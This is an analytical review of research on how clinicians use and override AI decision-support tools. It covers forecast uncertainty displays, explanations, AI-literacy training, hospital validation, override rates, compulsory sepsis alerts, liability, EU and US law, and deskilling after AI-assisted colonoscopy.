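Participants could use the forecasts but not the uncertainty bands. When looking for uncertain days, they often chose the day on which the band reached its highest or lowest point, which would be Tuesday in the example. The written explanation did not correct this mistake. Past forecasts helped participants find more of the days with the most uncertain absence forecast, but not the days with the least uncertain demand forecast.

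On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 without the band to 3.94 with it. It was 4.44 when they could also see past forecasts, but this did not differ significantly from either of the other versions. Practice may explain some of the apparent recovery, since participants always saw this version last.

Rollwagen and colleagues treat the fall in confidence as a drawback, but it could be an improvement if the planners had been too sure of the forecasts. To benefit from the band, however, they would need to become less confident about the uncertain days in particular, and most could not reliably identify those days. Participants gave only one confidence rating per version, so the study cannot show whether their confidence fell more for those days. Confidence was also not significantly related to how well participants answered the questions.

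A planner who reads the band correctly still has to decide what to do about it. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty". Another suggested scheduling spare staff when the absence forecast was very uncertain. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend including such suggestions in the display.

A simpler warning may be easier to use than a band. In the trial with flawed advice from ChatGPT-5.1, the cues that helped physicians included a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each case, based on assessments by three other language models. The physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, so the trial does not show which cue helped. Physicians could use these cues to see where to be careful without understanding why.

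### Explanations that people like

The Augsburg prototype also suggests changes to an existing schedule, such as giving a nurse the day off when her shift has too many staff. Hand-written rules produce these suggestions from the forecasts and limits on working time. Participants saw six suggestions with explanations and six without, and could accept or decline each one. The explanations were very short, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

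Of 49 comments about explanations, 32 were positive and only four negative, and several participants said that explanations made them trust the advice more or feel more willing to follow it. But they accepted almost as many of the six suggestions without explanations (4.44 on average) as with them (4.50), and their confidence was almost the same (5.69 and 5.75). Scores on the trust questionnaire did not increase (5.35 without explanations and 5.32 with them).

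Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked. With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%, while the share spent on the schedule fell from 71% to 64%. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that explanations replaced checking. They believe participants treated the explanation as reassurance, and that its presence may have mattered more than its content.

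That interpretation is plausible, but the eye-tracking data do not establish it. Explanations add text to read, so the schedule's share of viewing time would fall even if participants checked it for as long as before. They averaged less time on it (104 seconds instead of 124), but the researchers did not find a reliable change in absolute viewing times. An explanation can also make checking faster. If the stated reason is that Tuesday's early shift has too many staff, a planner can look straight at that shift and count.

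The researchers did not score any of the advice as right or wrong, so the acceptance figures cannot show whether explanations improved planners' choices either. A planner who accepted four suggestions in each version might have chosen better or worse ones with explanations. With only 16 participants, whose totals varied a lot, the study could easily have missed a real difference of half a suggestion. The participants all came from one hospital, worked on an invented ward and used a new tool for a short time. Three of them did not notice the explanations. However, the team was testing its own prototype and had no obvious reason to want disappointing results.

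The planners did show critical understanding of one limit of the software, but they knew about it from writing schedules rather than from the explanations or anything else on the screen. Several pointed out that the software had no information about their colleagues' wishes, and one said it was therefore important "for a human to take another look at it".

### Whether clinical explanations help to catch errors

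Experiments with known right answers are better suited to testing explanations. In an earlier experiment, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (*Fool Me Once?*, 2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each. An AI tool suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. Depending on the experimental condition, participants saw no explanation, a written one, a coloured map of the areas that had influenced the tool, or both.

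Written explanations alone led to more overreliance, and adding the map reduced it. The effect also depended on whether the explanation was factually correct, which three radiologists had rated separately from the suggestion. If both were wrong, the explanation could help participants notice the error. But when the explanation accurately described what was visible in the lungs and the suggested finding was wrong, it misled participants into agreeing.

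An explanation helps a clinician detect errors only if it tends to be less convincing when the output is wrong. Suppose a tool is right 70% of the time and gives convincing explanations for 90% of its right outputs and 80% of its wrong ones. An output with a convincing explanation is then only about 72% likely to be right. If the tool gives convincing explanations for only 30% of its wrong outputs, that figure rises to about 88%. The clinician may feel that she understands the tool in both cases, but only in the second does she learn much about whether to follow it. Language models make errors harder to detect because they can write fluent explanations for wrong answers.

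The tool in Kayser and colleagues' experiment is now old, but Yan, Fang and colleagues found a similar problem in a study of language models, *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026). They gave three US physicians 315 written cases with images and compared OpenAI's o3 model with web search and other tools, the same model without them, and the older GPT-4o. With tools, o3 showed its searches and calculations, so a physician could check some of the evidence.

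In one case, a young woman with asthma had a very fast heartbeat. The model without tools recommended adenosine, the standard first drug. The version with tools found a guideline that warned against adenosine in asthma and recommended verapamil, the right answer. A physician who sees this can read the guideline instead of having to trust the model.

The physicians found the reasoning of the version with tools trustworthy in 84% of cases. They also ranked the three models' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The version with tools ranked first for 95% of its right answers and 24% of its wrong ones, while the version without tools ranked first for 47% and 27%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the version with tools led to better-judged trust, and the combined difference was statistically significant. But nearly all of that difference comes from the right answers, and the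 rates for wrong answers are so close that the gap between them could easily be chance.

The ranking also makes both kinds of error hard to interpret. Physicians had to put one answer first even if all three were wrong, and the study could then count this as overreliance. If both versions of o3 were right, only one could come first, and the study counted the other as unfairly distrusted. The physicians were stating a preference between answers and did not have to treat anyone.

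The study's version with tools gave 49 wrong answers that the physicians ranked first. They ranked its answer first in only one of the 50 cases where they had rejected its reasoning, so at least 48 of the 49 wrong answers came with reasoning that the physician had found trustworthy. Seeing the reasoning helped physicians reject answers when it looked bad, but gave them little protection against wrong answers with convincing reasoning.

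In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested an interactive tool called AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics at three sites in China. For each patient, AICare draws a curve of predicted risk over time and lists the factors that contributed most. Clinicians can select a factor to add its history to the curve. A language model also writes a short summary with advice, which one chief physician called "boilerplate".

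Each clinician judged five patients with AICare and five from an ordinary digital summary. They reported less mental effort and more confidence with AICare. The researchers compared accuracy for eight of the participants, who made 29 of 40 decisions correctly with AICare (72.5%) and 25 of 40 with the summary (62.5%), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). The model itself was right for 80% of these patients.

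Senior clinicians using AICare explored the data more than junior ones, inspecting points on the risk curve more often and moving more between a patient's history and current values. Zhu and colleagues call this "adversarial verification" and suggest that junior clinicians used the tool mainly to structure their thinking. With AICare, seniors' accuracy rose from 56% to 80% and juniors' fell from 73% to 60%, but neither change was significant.

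The junior group in the accuracy comparison had only three members. Zhu and colleagues define junior clinicians as those with up to five years of experience, but they list only one such person at the hospital in question. The other two were probably nurses with 11 to 15 years of experience. The apparent effect of seniority might therefore partly reflect the difference between physicians and nurses.

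The study compared AICare with no AI, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the prediction. Separating them would require some clinicians to see AICare's risk score without the explanations. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports an earlier randomised experiment in which explanations did not fully offset the harm from a systematically biased model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce uncritical acceptance of AI recommendations and can increase trust in wrong ones.

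### What trials of training have measured

Training in AI literacy (the knowledge and skills to use AI sensibly) could help clinicians with every tool they use. It is hard to tell from the best-known trials whether it does, because all of their participants had the training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour course, but physicians without the course might have done just as badly or much worse.

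Akhtar (2025), in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, registered a trial for doctors with at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the answers. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes what appears to be the same trial, with 60 physicians in Pakistan. The trial tested whether access to ChatGPT helps trained doctors, so a positive result would not show that the training was responsible, since untrained doctors might have benefited too.

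*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that language models may help physicians more when hospitals combine them with literacy training. Comparing trials with and without training is a weak test of this, because the trials may also differ in the model, the cases and the physicians.

Teaching physicians to write better prompts is useful, but it is different from teaching them to detect errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test by Omar and colleagues, who put one false detail into each of 300 patient cases and gave the cases to six language models. The models elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their answers on average, and in 44% when the prompts were designed to prevent it. The better prompts reduced these errors, but a physician would still have to recognise the rest. The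 article argues that even trained doctors may miss errors that sound plausible.

Knowing the rules is also a separate skill. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* found that nurses at one Romanian centre who knew more about the law on AI were more likely to follow the procedures for using an early-warning system. The study surveyed the nurses only once, so it cannot show which came first. A nurse could also follow every procedure correctly, including the documentation, in response to a wrong alert.

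Confidence also does not show that clinicians can detect errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a tool's suggestion was right and 40% when it was wrong. They felt somewhat more confident with the tool (p = 0.058, just short of the usual threshold), but their confidence did not track its accuracy. A course that ends by asking participants how confident they feel could therefore get excellent ratings without improving safety.

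Training with deliberate errors exercises critical understanding more directly. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance* recommends simulations in which the AI gives wrong advice, and recommends that clinicians make their own assessment before consulting the AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked on diagnoses in an application with a chatbot. Practice alone may not be enough, since participants in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment accepted many wrong recommendations despite feedback after every case.

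To find out whether a training course works, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to take it or not, test everyone on the same mix of right and wrong outputs, and count both the wrong outputs they follow and the right ones they reject. Suppose a tool answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. If a course reduces the share of wrong outputs that clinicians follow from 50% to 30%, it prevents 20 errors. But if it also makes them more suspicious in general, so that they reject 10% of right outputs instead of 5%, it causes 45 new errors. The course would then reduce overreliance but lead to 25 more errors overall.

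### What the hospital can check

It may be unreasonable to expect individual clinicians to assess AI tools independently. Most of the Dutch clinicians said they lacked the expertise or resources to do this. They relied on developers and on the bodies that approve tools within a hospital. Clinicians use much of their other equipment in the same way. For example, a nurse does not test the laboratory's analyser before acting on a potassium result.

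A hospital can validate a tool before introducing it by comparing the tool's predictions on the hospital's own past records with what happened. It can then monitor the tool in use. This shows how well the tool performs on the hospital's patients, which a clinician usually cannot tell from experience.

Even a physician with strong AI literacy may be unable to detect a decline in a tool's accuracy from her own patients, mostly because she sees too few alerts. Suppose that 40% of a sepsis tool's alerts used to be correct, but only 25% are after the laboratory changes how it reports results. A physician who sees 20 alerts a year would then expect five correct ones instead of eight. She would see five or fewer in about one year in eight even without the change, so she has no good reason to suspect a problem. A hospital with 2,000 alerts a year would expect 500 correct ones instead of 800, a drop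 far too large to be due to chance.

Monitoring is also difficult. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never becomes seriously ill, a correct prediction may look like a false alarm. If clinicians decide whether the patient had sepsis, the alert may have influenced their judgement. Hospitals also need staff to do the monitoring and standards for judging the results. One of the Dutch clinicians complained that European device regulation includes no real clinical validation step, and wanted something like the successive trial phases for new drugs. Clinicians may also be unaware of existing checks, just as few respondents in the Wolters Kluwer survey knew of any guidelines for checking outputs.

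Validation also measures average performance, so a tool that works well on a ward can still be wrong about a particular patient. The clinician at the bedside may know that a high heart rate followed a walk to the bathroom, or that a patient's confusion is new. The hospital can help clinicians judge individual alerts by reporting its validation results in a usable form. "Of the last 100 alerts on this ward, 35 were correct" is more useful than an AUC for deciding how to respond to the next alert, and a nurse can understand it without extra training.

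## Tools in daily use: overrides, compulsory alerts and responsibility

Once a tool is running on a ward, a hospital can count how often clinicians act on its outputs. Unlike the experimental results, these counts come from the care of real patients, but they rarely include the reasons for clinicians' decisions. A physician may follow a recommendation because it persuaded her, because she would have done the same anyway, or because she expects trouble if she doesn't.

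### Estimated and recorded acceptance

Since 2019, software at a haemodialysis centre in Taiwan has recommended doses of iron and of a drug that stimulates red blood cell production to treat anaemia. For *Qualitative study on physicians’ acceptance of a clinical decision support system*, Yang, Cheng and Kuo (2025) interviewed 17 kidney specialists at the centre in 2022. All 17 found the software helpful and intended to keep using it, but they estimated that physicians adopted five to nine of every ten recommendations. The software uses hand-written rules, not AI, but as with many AI tools, physicians can accept the suggested dose or prescribe another.

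Such estimates depend on memory and on what each person counts as adoption. A physician who prescribes slightly less than the suggested dose might count that as accepting or rejecting the advice. The interviewer was also a senior colleague who had led earlier research on the software, which may have made the answers more favourable.

The earlier study, *Physician Compliance With a Computerized Clinical Decision Support System for Anemia Management* (Yang, Shu and colleagues, 2023), used the centre's records. In 2020, 78.6% of prescriptions matched the software's advice. When the researchers applied the same rules to records from 2016 to 2018, when no physician could have seen a recommendation, 56.2% matched. If nothing else had changed, the software would account for a rise of about 22 percentage points, and most of the matches in 2020 would have happened without it. The standard for a match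 was also loose, because the prescribed dose could differ from the suggested one by almost 50% if both raised or both lowered the previous dose.

| | Before the software (2016–2018) | With the software (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions matching its advice | 56.2% | 78.6% |
| Haemoglobin in the target range | 61.3% | 56.2% |
| Haemoglobin too low | 17.2% | 14.8% |
| Haemoglobin above the target range | 21.5% | 29.0% |

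As agreement with the software increased, fewer patients were in the target range for anaemia treatment. Fewer results were too low, but more were too high, and overdosing raises costs and is associated with higher mortality. A hospital that judged the software by its acceptance rate alone would not have noticed this overall decline. The study had no comparison group, so the software may not have caused these changes.

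*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a better way to find out what clinicians would have done without a tool. Penda, a clinic operator in Kenya, introduced a language-model tool that reviews clinicians' decisions and marks serious concerns in red. For clinicians without access, the tool ran without showing its warnings, so the team could count how many red warnings they would have received and how many they would have left unresolved. In the first month, clinicians who saw the warnings left only slightly fewer unresolved than those who did not.

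Penda then coached clinicians to enter their notes during the visit so that warnings arrived before the next step. Its clinical leaders also discussed cases in which acting on a warning had improved care. The share of unresolved warnings fell substantially. Reliance on a tool can therefore depend heavily on training and timing. But coaching clinicians to clear red warnings could also lead them to follow incorrect ones, which would lower the unresolved share too.

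Agreement rates can also overstate an AI tool's influence. *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning* reports that physicians' choices matched a tool's antibiotic recommendations in 87.8% of 90 cases, while treatment changed in 68.9%. So in at least 18.9% of cases, the physician agreed but the treatment stayed the same, perhaps because the patient was already on a suitable drug.

### What an override rate can mean

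Published override rates for AI alerts are scarce. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review from March 2026, covers 50 studies, of which only four documented an override rate, ranging from 12% to 38%. Six studies reported how often clinicians used the tool, and usage ranged from 45% to 89% of eligible cases. Nearly two thirds of the studies measured only technical performance.

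These override rates are low compared with those for ordinary medication alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* found that staff overrode 98% of 850,672 such alerts in 2023. Four studies are too few to conclude that clinicians prefer AI, and hospitals may be more likely to publish results for tools that staff accepted. Medication alerts also tend to interrupt a physician who has already chosen a drug, whereas an alert about a deteriorating patient may give her new information.

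A high override rate has at least three possible explanations. The first is that the alerts are poor. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, found that only a small share of a commercial model's alerts were correct, even when the researchers simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours. Alerts were also most frequent immediately after admission, when staff are usually examining the patient anyway. Clinicians could have been right to dismiss most of these alerts.

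Overrides can also reflect sound judgement about an alert that is reasonable in general. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a primary care alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%). In 88% of these overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those are sensible steps before prescribing a drug, and counting overrides as rejections would miss this. However, the clinicians chose these reasons from a list, and some may have picked whichever closed the alert fastest, so the researchers would have to check whether anyone repeated the measurement.

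Alert fatigue is the most worrying explanation, because it leads clinicians to dismiss correct alerts too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can turn overriding into a habit. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift had higher override rates than those with fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports. Nurses with more alerts probably also have sicker patients and less time, so the number of alerts may not be the cause.

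A hospital can distinguish fatigue from judgement by reviewing cases and calculating separate override rates for correct and incorrect alerts. Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are correct. Staff on the first ward override 720 of the 800 incorrect alerts and 20 of the 200 correct ones. Staff on the second ward override 74% of each kind, or 592 incorrect alerts and 148 correct ones. Both wards have an overall override rate of 74%, but staff on the second override 128 more correct alerts.

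The override rate also depends on who receives the alert. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) tried to predict which answers from a clinical language model users would reject, and the predictions improved substantially when they took into account context such as the type of clinician and the specialty. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, an October 2026 review, recommends that managers look at the reasons for overrides, later safety outcomes and differences between roles instead of a single rate.

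A very high response rate can be just as misleading. In a maternity unit that used an automated warning system with fixed criteria, nurses acknowledged more than 99% of 2,643 alerts, according to *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System*. But in 52% of cases, the nurse answered that the physician already knew and treatment was under way. Nurses may have answered the alerts diligently without learning much from them.

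### A sepsis score that demands an answer

Clinicians generally dislike alerts that block their work, but hospitals use them widely. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, reports that pop-ups that users must acknowledge before continuing were the most common form of alert in real deployments.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used the Epic sepsis tool. The emergency physicians complained that its alerts came late, and one said that relying on it would usually put them three or four hours behind their own diagnoses. The alert could fire for a patient they were already treating, and hospital policy still required a response. Staff could record that treatment had started or that they had told the physician. They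 could also silence the alert briefly, but it then fired again.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that clinicians experienced the tool as a competitor. It gave an answer to the final question, whether the patient had sepsis, while the clinicians were still working out what to test. One physician objected that the tool suggests sepsis, "so I have to do everything I'm supposed to do". In a hospital with a sepsis protocol, a risk score can start a series of expected actions even though it isn't an order, and a physician who does not take them may have to explain why.

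The word "competitor" is the researchers' interpretation, and most of the published complaints are more practical. The six clinicians thought the score was late, inaccurate and hard to explain, and they did not know what to do with it. Only one knew that the software also listed the factors behind the score. All six had learned to ignore the score, even though the hospital required a response to the alert. A log of responses might therefore show good compliance from clinicians the tool did not influence. The researchers recruited the six through their own contacts, so other users may be more satisfied.

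The team then built a prototype that predicts the risk of sepsis over the next four hours and suggests laboratory tests that would make the prediction more certain. Six clinicians who tried it preferred this kind of help. It leaves the diagnosis to the physician, but it would not necessarily remove the pressure, because a physician who skips a suggested test might have to justify that instead.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) describes another hospital, which gave nurses more discretion. They received the alerts from a deep-learning sepsis tool and decided whether to pass them on to physicians. They passed on about 55%, and the patients in those cases were more likely to receive antibiotics in time. The nurses may have passed on the clearest cases, which physicians would have treated promptly anyway. Still, mortality fell after the hospital introduced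 the tool, even though physicians did not receive every alert.

The kidney specialists in Taiwan also distinguished between advice and compulsion. None thought the anaemia software affected their professional judgement in normal use, and one explained that it had no mandatory elements. Another said that if they had to accept its advice, "It's no longer assistance—it's coercion". At the time, the software did not interrupt their work, and the centre neither rewarded nor punished compliance.

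### Nurses told to follow an alert

Some nurses report that they had much less freedom. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, describes an elderly emergency patient with dangerously low blood pressure in *AI enters the exam room* (Scientific American, February 2026). A sepsis alert appeared, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter and refused, because the patient's kidneys might not cope with the fluid. The charge nurse repeated the instruction. A physician who overheard them ordered a drug to raise the blood pressure instead.

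The hospital would not comment on the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. That may be true of its policy. In Hart's account, the software blocked nothing, and the pressure came from a colleague with more authority who was following a protocol.

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, followed an alert she thought was wrong. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises her account, which The Wall Street Journal published in June 2023. Beebe believed the algorithm had not allowed for her patient's leukaemia. She said she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong, so she drew blood for a test, which came back negative.

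UC Davis replied that the protocol was recommended but not required, and that nurses do not face discipline for an override unless it is blatantly against standards of care. It also said that a nurse who disagrees should use her judgement and contact the physician. Both accounts could be accurate. The nurse may feel she is asking permission when the hospital considers it a consultation, especially if the physician is busy or tends to side with the protocol. A nurse who doesn't know she may override an alert is also restricted in practice.

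Having to check alerts can restrict nurses even when the alerts do not determine treatment. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Bedside staff had to evaluate every one, which took them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that its tools are rigorously tested and that decisions remain with care teams, but it did not address Mitchell's complaint about the nurses' time.

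Surveys suggest these cases are not isolated, but don't establish how common they are. National Nurses United, a US union, surveyed 1,042 nurses. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those nurses, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. So about 16% of all respondents reported both a conflict with an algorithm and a limit on overriding it. Some of the conflicts were about staffing rather than treatment, and the union, which campaigns on AI in hospitals, has an interest in publicising them.

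A survey of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a market research firm, found that only 38% felt safe overriding AI. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 51% said their hospital used AI-derived data in performance reviews or coaching. About half had changed the order of care or the timing of their documentation to avoid negative flags, changes that would not appear in an override log.

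In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance on who is responsible for errors. They cite the union's survey and a Scientific American article for this, so their claim should not count as independent confirmation. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reports that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital used collective bargaining to win protections on AI in their new contract.

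### Blame for following and blame for refusing

Clinicians may feel restricted even when nobody has told them to follow an alert, because they expect to be held responsible for the result. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other staff between November 2025 and February 2026. A psychiatrist expected to be liable, as the clinician of record, for following a harmful recommendation. A cardiologist worried that a physician who disagreed with the AI would be asked why if the AI turned out to be right.

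An override button on the physician's screen would change very little for some nurses. One intensive care nurse was worried because she did not know how she could object if a physician gave an order based on AI advice that she thought was wrong. "Nurses carry risk but not authority," she said. A senior nurse on a cancer ward would trust a tool if the hospital had verified it, because she could not evaluate an algorithm herself.

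The interviewees all worked in Jordan, where they knew of no law on liability for clinical AI. Many said that without clear legal protection they would keep to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended, which would be underreliance if the tool were good. This is a prediction, since many were describing tools they expected to use, and one general practitioner had never seen AI in a clinic.

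The effect of blame on decisions depends on which mistake attracts more of it. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is right, *M* the harm to the patient from ignoring a right alert, and *T* the harm from following a wrong one. A clinician who considers only the patient should follow the alert when

p × M > (1 − p) × T.

If *M* is nine times *T*, she should follow alerts that are more than 10% likely to be right. Suppose she also fears blame for ignoring a correct alert, and that this matters to her as much as the harm itself. The left side doubles, and she will follow any alert that is more than about 5% likely to be right. When an alert is between about 5% and 10% likely to be right, she treats the patient although she expects the treatment to do more harm than good. If she equally fears blame for following a wrong alert, both sides double and the threshold returns to 10%, so she may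 feel a great deal of pressure without making different decisions.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that physicians are often blamed unequally for accepting and rejecting AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care did not similarly reduce the blame.

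Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked participants in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025) to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient if an AI tool had detected the abnormality, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so participants assigned more blame for disagreeing with a tool that was right. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced the blame, at least in the brain bleed case.

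A radiologist who knew of these results would have reason to order another scan whenever the AI flagged something, even if she was confident the flag was a false alarm. However, the participants judged short written cases, each working alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other, any of which could change the outcome. The experiments also cannot show how often physicians would face such a lawsuit.

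### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct rules on overriding a tool. It classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the risk of overreliance, and disregard or reverse an output. Hospitals must assign the oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A hospital that gave this job to the Jordanian nurse without letting her challenge an order would probably not meet that requirement.

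These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act's original timetable, they were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028. The Act's AI literacy provision took effect in February 2025. It required organisations that use AI to do what they could to give their staff sufficient knowledge, but did not specify training hours or require a test. The Commission's 2025 proposal included replacing this requirement with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training.

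EU countries also have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that explicitly cover software, including AI. For products that reach the market after that date, an injured patient can seek compensation from the manufacturer of a defective tool without proving negligence. The rules move some financial risk to developers, as Grote and colleagues would want, but a patient can still sue the hospital or the physician under national law.

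In the United States, the main federal rule covers the software rather than a clinician's right to refuse its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The exemption does not guarantee that their employers will give them time for that review or accept their conclusions.

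State laws add duties for clinicians. Since September 2025, Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review the records it creates and tell patients about its use. Unlike the Texas law, the European rules would also require the hospital to give the practitioner enough authority. For a nurse who disagrees with an alert, a union contract or hospital policy may therefore matter more than the Texas law or the federal exemption.

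### Skill loss after AI use

Clinicians' fear of losing skills has some support from clinical practice, mainly from a colonoscopy study. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The centres still performed some colonoscopies without AI, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations in the three months before and after its introduction.

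The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the physician finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. In unassisted examinations, it fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 physicians had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

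Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI made the physicians less attentive or less motivated when they worked without it. This differs from losing a skill, because a physician used to a marker on the screen may search less carefully without one but still be able to find the same growths when she concentrates. A reminder could correct inattention, while regaining a lost skill would require practice.

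The patients or working conditions may also have changed. The study was observational, and the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients but could not rule out others. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so physicians may have been more tired or hurried. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before its introduction. If the AI helped physicians find growths, as intended, one would expect a higher rate than before. The lower rate suggests that something else, such as workload or the mix of patients, may have contributed to the fall, although severe skill loss that the AI only partly made up for would produce the same pattern.

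A stronger study would include physicians who never received the AI over the same months, and would withdraw it from some of the others to see whether their detection rate recovered. The Polish result is also hard to apply to ward alerts, because the colonoscopy tool helps with the same visual search throughout an examination, whereas a sepsis alert concerns only some patients and physicians still diagnose the rest without it.

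Evidence from the other tools in daily use is weaker and more mixed. Twelve of the 17 kidney specialists in Taiwan mentioned a risk of dependence, particularly for less experienced physicians. Some admitted that when busy they followed a recommendation without reassessing the patient, and some thought physicians might not adjust a dose if the software made no suggestion. But 11 said its recommendations stimulated their thinking, and some younger physicians said they relied on it less as they gained experience. A nurse trainer in Michigan told The Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trusted the algorithm over their own observations. Nobody tested these clinicians' skills before and after they started using the software, so their accounts cannot show whether dependence or learning had the larger effect.
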